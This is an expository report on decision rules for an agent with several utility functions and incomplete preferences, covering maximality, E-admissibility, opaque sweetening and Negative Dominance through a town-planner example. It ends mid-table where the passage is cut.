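# Decision rules for an agent with several utility functions and no single ranking

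## Several utility functions, one agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In the standard model, the agent has one utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. This function ranks everything the agent could face, and choosing well means taking the highest-ranked option.

A single utility function describes many agents badly. A town planner may care about housing and wildlife but have no rate at which one makes up for the other. A trustee may answer to three heirs who want different things. Theorists can describe such an agent by giving it several utility functions at once. The agent then has a clear preference only where the functions agree, but it must still act where they disagree. Economists and philosophers have proposed different rules for doing so: keep every option that no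 other beats, add the functions up, treat them as parties to a vote or a bargain, or give priority to whichever one does worst. Some of these rules need information that the functions do not contain. Some leave the agent open to a series of trades that makes it worse off by every one of its utility functions. A rule that gives sensible answers on six options can also give bad ones when the agent searches through millions.

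### Preference, lotteries and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between two options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) adds a stability condition, under which a person prefers *a* to *b* only if the attraction to *a* lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in the context. Decision theorists usually also assume that preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are transitive if an agent that considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also considers A at least as good as C. They are complete if, for any two options, the agent considers at least one of them at least as good as the other. An agent with complete preferences therefore judges any option to be better than, worse than, or as good as any other.

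Most real options have uncertain results. Theorists model such an option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility would give up the toss for a sure outcome worth 6.

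In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function if its preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, and also meet two conditions on how lotteries mix and on how comparisons behave in the limit. They had doubts about completeness, conceding that "one may doubt whether a person can always decide" between two alternatives. They remarked that a theory without the assumption would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they did not work out. The assumption stayed in the textbooks anyway. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, suggest that the main argument for it has been that it makes the mathematics easier.

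### A committee and its unanimous verdicts

In this report, a *committee* is the set of utility functions that together represent one agent's values, and a *member* is one of those functions. The agent has a *unanimous preference* for X over Y when every member assigns X at least as much utility as Y and at least one assigns it more. Two options are *unranked* when one member assigns more utility to the first and another assigns more to the second. They are equally good if every member assigns them the same utility. An agent with at least one unranked pair of options has *incomplete preferences*.

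One small example illustrates every rule. The agent has two utility functions, u1 and u2, and six options. For the planner, the options could be building sites, with u1 as each site's score for housing and u2 as its score for wildlife.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Unanimously preferred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | nothing |
| B | 0 | 10 | nothing |
| C | 7 | 7 | D |
| D | 4 | 4 | nothing |
| A+ | 11 | 1 | A |
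| B+ | 1 | 11 | B |

Six options make fifteen pairs, and this committee ranks only three of them: A+ over A, B+ over B, and C over D. The other twelve are unranked, even some that look easy, such as A and D. D is a mediocre site, well below C on both counts, but it scores 4 for wildlife and A scores 0. A scores six more points than D for housing, and the two functions do not determine whether that makes up for four fewer points for wildlife. An option is *maximal* if no other available option is unanimously preferred to it. The maximal options are A+, B+ and C when all six sites are available, but A, B and D are all maximal when they are the only sites available.

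A tie on one member does not block a preference, so a small price change can determine whether an option is beaten. Gorno and Rivello describe a consumer, Ann, who buys amounts q1 and q2 of two goods and whose committee consists of u = q1 + q2 and v = q1 + 2q2. A unit of the first good scores 1 on both functions. A unit of the second scores 1 on u and 2 on v, so she prefers it. Now suppose the second good costs slightly more than the first, and Ann has just enough money for one unit of the first. If she spends it all on the second good, she gets slightly less than a unit, which scores just under 1 on u and just under 2 on v, so the two purchases are unranked. Nothing she can afford beats a unit of the first good, however small the price difference, but a unit of the second good beats it when the prices are equal.

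### Where a committee comes from

The most familiar reason for an agent to have several utility functions is that it holds several values. Mandler argues in *Economics without Preferences* that people can be of several minds about a trade-off when the goods do not provide different amounts of one common benefit, and that they can lack a preference without being irrational. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of a gardener who judges vegetables by their taste, their price and how many meals they will provide. Each criterion can supply one utility function in the agent's set. An agent unsure which moral theory is true can likewise include a utility function for each theory.

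An agent can also be a group, such as a coalition that bargains as a single party and has as many utility functions as it has people (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, 2002 draft). Welfare economists have long applied unanimous preference to the citizens of a society under the name of Pareto dominance. One state of society dominates another when nobody finds it worse and somebody finds it better.

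An agent may also have one objective that it, or its adviser, knows only roughly. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with a class of candidate models of what a person wants, remove those that conflict with what the person has said, and accept a comparison only if it holds in every remaining model. Suppose a person has told the adviser only that she prefers an option scoring (0, 0, 2) on three criteria to one scoring (0, 4, 0), and the adviser assumes that a criterion on which two options tie doesn't affect how they compare. It follows that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), since only the tied first score has changed. The adviser can't tell whether she prefers (1, 1, 1) or (0, 2, 2), because some remaining models rank the first higher and others the second.

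New information affects these sources differently. If the committee represents ignorance about one true objective, each new statement from the person can remove members, so that unranked pairs become ranked. If it represents plural values, the planner may know everything about the sites and still leave A and B unranked. Cailloux and Destercke note that some established methods for choosing on several criteria can likewise leave two options incomparable even when the person's preferences are fully specified.

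Manolo draws a parallel between an agent with several utility functions and models by Truman Bewley and others in which the disagreement is in the agent's beliefs. The agent in these models has one utility function and several probability distributions, and compares options by their expected utility under each distribution.

### Unranked options and equally good options

Someone who cannot say which of two jobs is better does not always find them equally good. The usual way to check is to improve one of the jobs slightly. If she found them equally good, another fifty dollars a year on the first should make her prefer it. Often she still cannot say which is better, although she has no doubt that the first job with the extra money is better than the first job without it.

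The committee reproduces this pattern. A+ is A with one extra point on each utility function, so the agent prefers A+ to A. But B still scores nine points higher than A+ on u2, and A+ scores eleven points higher than B on u1, so A+ and B stay unranked. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B.

That last step depends on transitivity, which a defender of completeness could give up instead. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions the inference needs. It treats the small-improvement argument as one of three possible "small amendment arguments" for the same conclusion, and distinguishes a strong and a weak version. It also argues that failing the small-improvement test need not reveal a problem with a person's rationality, and arguably does so only if the underlying relation is complete. Among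 the six options, an agent with complete preferences that prefers neither A nor B must hold them equally good, and the same goes for A+ and B. Transitivity then requires A+ and A to be equally good, but A+ is better than A. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids this contradiction because it can prefer neither of two options without holding them equally good.

The same difference can appear in what someone buys. Gorno and Rivello describe a version of Ann who, at equal prices, sometimes buys one unit of the first good and sometimes one unit of the second. The price of the second good then rises by half. If her preferences are complete, her earlier purchases mean she was indifferent, so she should now always buy the first good. If the two purchases were unranked, she may keep buying the second good even though she now gets less of it.

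However, a small improvement cannot show why two options are unranked. A person who has one true ranking but does not yet know it may also remain undecided after the extra fifty dollars is added.

### Do people choose this way?

Older evidence for incompleteness comes from people who give different answers to what is logically the same question. Cailloux and Destercke report a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues that compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000 a year. When the experimenters asked people to choose, 48% of 104 subjects took the full clean-up. When they instead asked for the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive, and inferred preferences from the answers, only 12% of 170 subjects favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count this as a failure of completeness because their definition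 requires a preference to survive irrelevant changes. On a looser definition, one could say that these people had a complete preference each time and that the question changed it.

More recent experiments test for incompleteness directly. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave subjects monetary gambles, estimated their preferences from their choices, and paid them according to the estimated preferences instead of the choices. They found that 39% of subjects expressed incompleteness, distinct from indifference. The rate was about the same among subjects who were certain of their beliefs, and also when the odds were objective. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes, so these subjects look more like agents with several utility functions than agents with several probability distributions.

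*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) uses a mechanism that identifies the choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce, so any other choice reveals an inability to rank the options. Many of the choices that did not fit subjective expected utility did not fit more flexible models of complete preferences either. Participants sometimes randomised because their preferences were incomplete, and sometimes because they were indifferent or deliberately hedging.

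These experiments were designed for the purpose, but Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, ask what one can learn from choices when the researcher doesn't control which menus people face. In their model, a person chooses maximal options of an incomplete preference. They prove that dropping completeness makes it computationally hard to check whether a set of choices fits the model, and that the check may even take an infinite amount of data. Part of the difficulty is that when a person with incomplete preferences rejects an option for good, something on the menu must beat it, but the choice need not reveal what. If the person's preferences were complete, the option taken would be at least as good as any option left.

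Cajueiro and Ribeiro then built tools that also work with records showing only some of the options a person would have been willing to take, and used them to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing choice experiments. With such partial records, a good fit is weak evidence for a model unless the model also rules out a fair share of the choices people might have made, because an agent that left every pair unranked could pick anything from any menu.

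### The multi-utility theorem

So far the committee has been a convenient way to describe an agent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that it is more than that. Their result covers any agent whose preferences over lotteries, complete or not, are transitive and satisfy two conditions.

The first condition, independence, is that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison makes no difference. If the agent holds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, then for any lottery r and any probability λ strictly between 0 and 1, it also holds λp + (1 − λ)r at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r. The other condition, continuity, is that comparisons carry over to limits. If the lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and the agent holds each pₙ at least as good as qₙ, then it holds p at least as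 good as q.

The theorem says that a preference satisfies both conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. In other words, the preference is the unanimous verdict of a committee. The proof requires the space of outcomes to be compact, a technical condition that every finite list of outcomes meets.

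The idea of the proof can be stated briefly when there are finitely many outcomes. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, and moving from q to p changes that list by p − q. A change is favourable if the agent regards it as no worse than staying put. Independence implies that only the direction of a change matters, so a favourable change remains favourable when scaled up or down. Together with transitivity, it also implies that the sum of two favourable changes is favourable. The favourable changes therefore form a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero, and continuity ensures that the wedge includes its boundary. Any closed wedge of this kind is the set of points that lie on, or on one chosen side of, every plane in some family of planes through the tip. Each plane corresponds to a list of numbers, one per outcome, and this list is a utility function. If the preference is complete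 and the agent is not indifferent to everything, the wedge fills half the space and a single plane is enough, which gives the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem.

Robert Aumann had opened this line of research in 1962 with a more modest aim. He looked for a single utility function that gives a higher expected value to whatever the agent prefers and the same value to whatever it finds equally good. In the example, u1 + u2 is such a function, but Manolo explains that it loses information. The sum gives C a value of 14 and A a value of 10, which doesn't show that the agent had left the two unranked. Maximising the sum leads to a maximal option but doesn't identify the others. The committee preserves all of the agent's rankings and also shows where it has none.

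*Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) gives a similar account without lotteries, starting from the trades an agent counts as improvements. The utility functions compatible with those trades form a cone, and for a finite set of options, the agent's preferences are exactly the rankings shared by every function in the cone.

An agent that meets the theorem's conditions has the preferences that some committee would give it, but it need not consult several utility functions when it deliberates.

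### No weights and no common units

More than one committee can represent the same preference, and this matters a great deal for the choice of a rule. A second theorem in Manolo's draft shows that two committees represent the same preference if and only if they expand to the same set. Expanding a committee means adding every utility function that can be built by multiplying members by non-negative numbers, adding the results together, adding a constant, and taking limits.

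Suppose first that we multiply u1 by 10, so that A becomes (100, 0), B stays at (0, 10) and C becomes (70, 7). Each utility function orders all lotteries as before, and the same pairs are unranked. But if the agent adds the two numbers, C had the highest total on the original scale, with 14 against 10 for both A and B, while A has the highest on the new scale, with 100 against 77 for C. Nothing in the agent's preferences makes one scale right and the other wrong.

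We are just as free to add a constant to a utility function. If we add 100 to every value of u2, A becomes (10, 100) and C becomes (7, 107). Someone who judges an option by its lower number would have picked C before the change, since 7 is more than 0, but would now pick A, since 10 is more than 7.

Unanimous preferences don't even determine the number of members. Suppose we add a third member that is the plain average of u1 and u2, which gives A a 5 and C a 7. The unanimous preferences stay the same, because the average agrees with u1 and u2 whenever they agree, and any conflict between them remains. But the vote between A and C changes from one to one to two to one for C. If we instead add two mixtures that lean towards u1, one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.8 and 0.2, they give A a 9 and an 8, and C a 7 both times, so A wins three to one.

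In this example, the preference determines the two outermost members, u1 and u2, each up to its own unit and zero. The set may or may not include utility functions between them. A rule that adds the members up, compares their levels or counts how many members favor an option therefore needs information that the agent's preferences over lotteries do not supply.

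## Keeping every option that no other beats

The most cautious rule for an agent with several utility functions is to keep every maximal option and throw out the rest. Say that X *beats* Y when the agent unanimously prefers X to Y. For a menu S, the rule, which decision theorists call *maximality*, keeps

M(S) = {X in S : no Y in S beats X}.

The rule keeps all three options on the menu {A, B, D}, where every pair is unranked. It also keeps all three on {A, B, C}, although C, at (7, 7), is a much better compromise than D, at (4, 4). The rule removes D only when C is also on the menu.

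The rule always keeps at least one option when the menu is finite. Suppose the agent starts from any option and keeps moving to one that beats it. Each move raises at least one member's score and lowers none, so the agent can never return to an option it has left and must eventually reach one that nothing beats. When the menu is infinite, the rule may keep nothing. If the planner cared only about housing, and sites could have any housing score below 10 but not 10 itself, every site would lose to a slightly better one.

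### Choosing without a best option

Textbook decision rules usually require a best option, one that is at least as good as everything else on the menu. The best options and the maximal options are the same when preferences are complete, but they can differ for a committee. Neither A nor B is at least as good as the other, so {A, B} has two maximal options and no best one. An agent that insisted on a best option could choose neither.

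Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that an agent may have to choose even if it hasn't finished judging its options, which he calls "decisional inescapability". Such an agent can still choose an option that it ranks below no other.

The statistician Peter Walley adopted the same rule in a 1991 book for an agent that has one utility function but several probability distributions. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates it with a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. A bettor chooses among six gambles, and maximality removes two of them. Of the remaining four, one pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays the reverse, a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the last pays 2.35 either way. A bettor who settled on a single probability of heads would usually be left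 with one gamble, but which one depends on whether that probability is below 2/5, between 2/5 and 2/3, or above 2/3. Troffaes takes this as a reason not to pick a probability the bettor has no evidence for.

### Keeping only what is best for some member

In *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test for agents that can't settle on one probability distribution, and he later extended it to agents that can't settle on one utility function. The test, *E-admissibility* (E for "expectation"), keeps an option only if it is best according to at least one of the functions the agent still takes seriously.

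Suppose those functions are just u1 and u2. In {A, B, C}, A is best by u1 and B is best by u2. C is best by neither, so the test rejects it, although it is only three points short of the top score on each. The test rejects D from {A, B, D} for the same reason. With only these two functions and none in between, the test does not distinguish a good compromise like C from a poor one like D.

The result changes if the agent also considers mixtures of its utility functions. A mixture is a weighted average, w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2, where w lies between 0 and 1. Under this mixture, A is worth 10w, B is worth 10(1 − w), and C is worth 7 for every w. C is at least as good as A when w is 0.7 or less, and at least as good as B when w is 0.3 or more. So C is best when w lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and E-admissibility now keeps it.

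A good reason to include the mixtures is that the same agent can be described with or without the average of u1 and u2 as a third member. A test that uses only the listed members keeps C if the average is listed and rejects it otherwise. Once all mixtures are included, the result depends only on the agent's preferences, and changing the units doesn't affect it. If the planner multiplies u1 by 10, the range of weights that favour C shifts to roughly 0.04 to 0.19, but it doesn't disappear.

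Levi gives a different argument for the same conclusion. A mixture respects every comparison on which the members agree, so an agent that has not decided between its members has no basis for ruling the mixture out. Levi's *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* gives the example of a joint decision about the Iraq War. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to cut and run, and each puts a phased withdrawal second. Levi scores each man's favourite at 1 and his least favourite at 0. If both give the phased withdrawal less than 0.5, it is "second worst" and the pair may not choose it. If both give it 0.5 or more, it is "second best" and they may. By this test, D is second worst and C is second best.

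Levi then treats being second worst as the exact condition for exclusion, which isn't quite right. If George gives the phased withdrawal 0.6 and Tony gives it 0.3, it isn't second worst, yet no mixture makes it best. In this example, some mixture makes it best exactly when the two scores add up to at least 1.

When options tie, Levi's test can keep one that another beats. Suppose A is worth (10, 0) and a new site is worth (10, 5). The new site beats A, but A still ties for best by u1, so it passes the test. Troffaes deals with the corresponding problem for gambles by removing beaten options before applying the test, and the same step works for a committee.

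### An option that is never best

D is maximal in {A, B, D}, but no mixture makes it best. D is worth 4 under every mixture. It is worth at least as much as A only when the weight on u1 is 0.4 or less, and at least as much as B only when that weight is 0.6 or more. D comes closest to being best when the weight is 0.5, where A and B are each worth 5.

A fair lottery over A and B also has an expected utility of 5 on both functions. It therefore beats D, which is odd because neither A nor B does.

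These two facts about D are connected, because an option is best under some mixture exactly when no lottery over the menu is better for every member. If a mixture makes an option X best, then the value of any lottery under that mixture is an average of values no higher than X's, so the lottery can't be better than X for every member. We can see the converse by plotting the options with u1 on one axis and u2 on the other. The lotteries over A and B fill the straight line between them, and C lies above this line and D below it. For any option below the line, some lottery gives both members more, and no mixture makes the option best. So if the menu includes lotteries, D is no longer maximal, and maximality and E-admissibility keep the same options.

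Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues credit Walley with this result for sets of probabilities and extend it in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The result requires the set to include its boundary, as a finite committee with all its mixtures always does. For a set missing part of its boundary, Schervish and colleagues construct an option that is never best even though no lottery beats it.

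The two rules also agree on any menu of two options, as Troffaes notes. The table compares them on four menus.

| Menu | Maximality | E-admissibility, u1 and u2 only | E-admissibility, all mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, D} | A, D | A, D | A, D |
| {A, B, C} | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C |
| {A, B, D} | A, B, D | A, B | A, B |
| {A, B, D} and all lotteries over them | A, B and lotteries over A and B | A, B | A, B and lotteries over A and B |

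The first and third rows show that E-admissibility keeps D when A is the only alternative, and by symmetry when B is, but drops D when both are available. Many theorists dislike this behavior. It violates a common consistency condition, which says that an option acceptable in each of two menus should stay acceptable when the menus are combined. Maximality satisfies the condition because it compares options two at a time. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, accepts E-admissibility's violation. An agent that takes D over A has found D the best of the two under some of its functions, which doesn't commit it to finding D best under any function once B is also available.

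Levi's own complaint is that maximality ignores how large the differences in value between options are. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can refuse to bet or take one of two gambles that win in opposite states. Each gamble wins $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, and the agent has no idea which state is more likely. In a second version, each gamble wins $45 or loses $55. If we rescale the payoffs in each version so that the worst is 0 and the best is 100, refusing is worth 45 in the first version and 55 in the second. E-admissibility rejects refusal in the first version and allows it in the second, while maximality allows it in both.

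Walley answered that we can reasonably assume the agent has lotteries available, in which case the two rules agree. Levi replied that menus that include lotteries are the exception, and that if every menu included every lottery over its options, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options. The planner may well have a coin but no authority to use it to decide where a housing estate goes. That makes it less clear why a lottery the planner can't choose should rule out D.

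The case against D is stronger if the committee represents ignorance about one true objective. Suppose u1 and u2 are on a common scale, and the planner has some credence that u1 is the true measure of value and some credence that u2 is. Each site's expected value is then an average of u1 and u2 weighted by those credences, and no weights make D the best site. This argument doesn't apply to a planner who simply holds two values, because that planner has no such credences.

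### Strong maximality

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, objects to maximality for another reason. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, finds Y and Z equally good, and can't rank X against Z. On the menu {X, Y, Z}, maximality rejects Y but keeps Z. Bradley thinks an agent that finds two options equally good should allow both or neither, and proposes a rule called *strong maximality*. As the essay *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains it, the agent first eliminates every option to which it prefers another. It then eliminates any option it finds equally good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. In this example, the agent eliminates Y and then Z, which leaves only X.

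A committee never has preferences of this kind, because if every member gives Y and Z the same utility, anything that beats Y also beats Z. Bradley proves more generally that the two rules agree whenever preferences are transitive, so strong maximality makes a difference only for agents with intransitive preferences.

Bradley's example of such an agent is a teacher who has only a range of scores for each student in maths and English, and who treats overlapping ranges as level. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and level with him at English, so the teacher ranks Ann higher. Carol is better than Bob at maths and worse at English, and the teacher ranks the two equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Maximality allows the teacher to pick Ann or Carol, but strong maximality allows only Ann. This result depends on ranking Bob and Carol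 equally. A committee with one member for each subject would leave them unranked, and strong maximality would then allow Carol as well.

Strong maximality can also rule out every option. Bradley shows that it permits at least one option from every finite menu if and only if the preferences are *Suzumura consistent*. This means that the agent never strictly prefers the last option in a chain to the first when each option in the chain is at least as good as the next.

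### Picking from what remains

Suppose the planner applies maximality to {A, B, C} and all three sites remain. Bradley distinguishes the choices that an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. The planner's preferences permit all three sites and require none, so something else has to determine the final choice. Bradley suggests it could be the framing of the problem, the option that happened to stand out, or a social convention.

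The simplest method is to pick one of these options arbitrarily. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay in one direction with a bucket of water in another. Once the mule has taken a few steps towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay. Arbitrary picking is harmless in a single choice like this one, but an agent that picks afresh at each choice in a series can end up worse off.

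If the agent values lotteries by their expected utility, a random draw can be worse on every function than an available option, even though it looks fairer. A fair coin toss between A and B is worth (5, 5), while C is worth (7, 7). So the planner may choose A or B, but should not toss a fair coin between them while C is available. An equal draw among all three sites is worth about 5.7 on each function, so C beats it too. On {A, B, D}, leaving D out of the draw makes the draw better for both members. The result of an equal draw also depends on how many similar options there are. If a developer submits nine more sites with the same scores as A, the draw will probably choose one of those ten.

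Levi's solution is to apply a second criterion to the E-admissible options. One candidate is *security*, which ranks each option by the lowest expected utility that any of the agent's functions gives it. On {A, B, D}, with mixtures admitted, only A and B are E-admissible. Both have a lowest score of 0, so the planner may choose either. D's lowest score is 4, but D is already excluded. If B becomes unavailable, D is E-admissible again and ranks highest on security, so the planner may no longer choose A. Removing B, which the planner did not have to choose, therefore changes whether A is allowed. Walley would let an agent apply the same criterion to all the maximal options, which would select D from {A, B, D}.

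Levi treats security as optional and allows other secondary criteria. Security is easier to apply to his gambles, which all pay in dollars, than to a committee whose members have no common scale.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin work with sets of probability distributions and propose scoring each option by the share of the set under which it is best. They also define a criterion between the two rules, with a setting for how far a maximal option may fall short of E-admissibility. If we apply the score to the weights on u1 and u2, C gets 40% and A and B get 30% each, so the planner would choose C. But if we multiply u1 by 10, A gets about 81%, C about 15% and B about 4%. Probabilities don't have this scaling problem because they already share a scale.

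### How much the rule leaves open

Maximality often rules out few options. Of the six sites on the full menu, it keeps A+, B+ and C, the three the planner was most likely to be debating already. The problem gets worse as the committee grows. Suppose each member independently scores a hundred options at random. With two members, about five options are maximal on average. With ten members, the chance that one given option beats another is 1 in 1,024, so on average at least ninety of the hundred are maximal. Members of a real committee would usually agree more than this, but a large committee whose members often disagree will still rule out little.

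The usual reply is that a long list may accurately describe the agent's position. Troffaes points out that, under both maximality and E-admissibility, the set of acceptable options shrinks as the agent's beliefs become more definite. But a worst-case rule usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing. This reply works well where the committee represents missing information, since the adviser from Cailloux and Destercke can shorten the list by asking another question. It is less helpful to a planner with two settled values, who still has to build somewhere. But a rule that named one site would need a trade-off between housing and wildlife that the planner doesn't have.

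The reply doesn't justify keeping D, however. The planner's utility functions already distinguish C from D, since C is best under a wide range of mixtures and D is best under none. E-admissibility with all mixtures uses this information without needing a common scale, while maximality uses it only if the menu includes lotteries. But E-admissibility depends on how each utility function ranks lotteries, so a planner who can only rank the sites for housing and for wildlife has to fall back on maximality.

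## Lotteries over unranked prizes

A fair lottery over A and B beats D, although neither site beats D on its own. This result comes from comparing the expected utilities of the lottery and D for each committee member. Some philosophers think an agent shouldn't compare lotteries this way when their prizes are unranked.

### Two boxes and a bonus

The standard test case, now called *opaque sweetening*, comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In the planner's version, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the permit for site A and which holds the permit for B. The left box also contains a small bonus, which turns A into A+ or B into B+. The planner must take one box without looking inside.

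| | Heads | Tails | Expected u1 | Expected u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left box | A+ (11, 1) | B+ (1, 11) | 6 | 6 |
| Right box | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The left box has the higher expected utility for both members. But A+ and B are unranked, as are B+ and A, so whichever way the coin lands, the planner won't prefer the left box's contents to the right's. Must the planner still take the left box?

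Hare found arguments for both answers, which Bales, Cohen and Handfield set out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. One argument for the left box is that it comes with the bonus, and the planner knows of nothing in favour of the right box. Another compares the case with a simpler game, in which a single closed box holds A or B, depending on the toss, and the planner may take it with or without the bonus. Obviously the planner should take the bonus. In both games, the planner chooses between an even chance of A+ or B+ and an even chance of A or B. So if only the chances of each prize matter, the planner must take the left box in the original case.

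Hare leaned towards *prospectism*, which permits an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one completion of the agent's preferences. A completion fills in the missing rankings without changing existing ones. Weighted averages of u1 and u2 do this, so prospectism closely resembles Levi's E-admissibility with all mixtures. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, and so gives the left box the higher expected utility.

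The main argument for the other answer is that the planner already knows they would have no preference between the boxes if they could see inside, and it seems permissible to defer to someone who has the same values and more information. Hare also described a rule that gives this answer, *deferentialism*, which lets the agent use a different completion for each result of the coin toss. If we judge the heads result by u2 and the tails result by u1, the right box scores 10 both times and the left box scores 1.

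Deferentialism lets an agent weight a good differently depending on a lottery's outcome, which causes trouble even when only one good is at stake. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, shows that the agent can refuse a fair coin flip that would either gain it 100 units of a good or lose it 1 unit of the same good. The agent can give the good a weight of 0.001 if the coin brings the gain and 0.999 if it brings the loss, so the gain counts for 0.1 and the loss for 0.999.

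### The case for taking either box

Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call *Competitiveness*, rather than deferentialism as a whole. It permits an option if its outcome is no worse than any alternative's in every state of the world. Both boxes pass this test. In the game with one box, the planner prefers having the bonus whichever permit is inside, so refusing the bonus fails the test. Bales and colleagues think this difference between the games matters, even though the chances are the same.

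Bales and colleagues also change the odds, so that the planner rolls a die and A goes into the left box only on a six. In the corresponding game with one box, the planner should still take the bonus, but with two boxes prospectism now permits choosing either box. They call this a surprising mismatch between the rule and the intuition behind it.

This is less surprising given the committee's numbers. With the die, the right box has a five in six chance of holding A, so its expected u1 is about 8.3, against 2.7 for the left box even with the one-point bonus. In this example, the left box is better for both members only if its chance of holding A is between 45% and 55%.

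Bales and colleagues have a better objection to the argument that only one box has a reason in its favour. In their example, a charity offers two boxes to someone whose house has burnt down. A coin toss decides which box holds a voucher for a suit shop and which holds a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right box also holds a dollar. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher is in the left box and the charity adds a suit to each box. The person would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything else on offer, and only the left box can provide both. But the chances of getting each voucher and the suit, taken separately, are the same for both boxes, so counting them separately favours the right box because of the dollar. This shows that we can't just count the good things in each box. Prospectism compares whole outcomes and allows the person to take the left box, so the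 example doesn't refute it.

*Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (Schoenfield 2014) describes a donor who can give to a meals programme or an arts programme, where neither gift would be better than the other. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor can't remember which is which. Going east would also let the donor give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase, so every value function gives going east the higher expected value. Yet the donor is certain that, even with the lift, going east won't produce a better outcome than going west. Schoenfield concludes that either direction is permissible, because we care about expected value as a means of obtaining value. Schoenfield says that a theory that demands more than this has an "expected-value fetish".

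This argument applies only if the donor is certain that neither outcome is better. Schoenfield accepts that someone who thinks one of them may be better can have good reason to take the bonus. The argument is therefore weak if the planner's two utility functions are rival guesses about one true measure of value, since the left box is the better bet on either guess, by 6 to 5. The dispute is about committees that represent plural values.

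Even there, permitting either option creates a problem that doesn't depend on hidden bonuses. In an example adapted from Lederman, one proposal affects only housing, which loses 4 points on heads and gains 4 on tails. Another affects only wildlife, which loses 2 points on heads and gains 4 on tails. A planner who values each score at its average should regard the first as worth nothing and the second as worth a point of wildlife. But the two results are unranked on both heads and tails, so Competitiveness permits the first proposal. It therefore conflicts with an ordinary way of valuing gambles that affect only one good.

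### Negative Dominance

The choice between D and the lottery over A and B raises a different problem from the choice between the boxes. The left box can yield A+, which the planner prefers to A, a possible prize of the right box, although A+ and A never turn up on the same toss. In the lottery, by contrast, the planner prefers neither A nor B to D.

Lederman (2023) proposes an axiom called *Negative Dominance* in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this axiom, an agent may prefer lottery f to lottery g only if it prefers some possible prize of f to some possible prize of g. The axiom is hard to deny if preferences are complete, because breaking it would then mean preferring f even though every prize of g is at least as good as every prize of f.

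Lederman thinks the axiom is also plausible for unranked prizes. If an agent doesn't care about gambling for its own sake, its preference for a lottery should come from a preference for one of the prizes. Suppose the planner has no preference among A, B and D, and we replace A and B with a coin toss between them. It would be strange if the choice between the coin toss and D were now easy. This is less strange under Levi's rule, which already rules out D when all three options are available, but Lederman doubts that D should be ruled out there.

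Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, the condition that mixing the same lottery into both sides of a comparison makes no difference. Lederman's proof assumes that more of either good is better, and that the agent values a gamble at its average when only one score varies. It doesn't require the agent to have a committee. We can adapt the proof to the planner by adding some imaginary sites.

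D, at (4, 4), is as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of (10, 4) and a one-third chance of (−8, 4), because u2 stays at 4 and u1 averages 4. For the same reason, D is as good as a two-thirds chance of (4, 10) and a one-third chance of (4, −8). By Independence, D is also as good as a coin toss between these two gambles. The second column of the table shows the result.

| Chance | As good as D | After two improvements |
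|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (10, 4) | (10, 4) |
| 1/6 | (4, −8) | (10, −8) |
| 1/3 | (4, 10) | (4, 10) |
| 1/6 | (−8, 4) | (−8, 10) |

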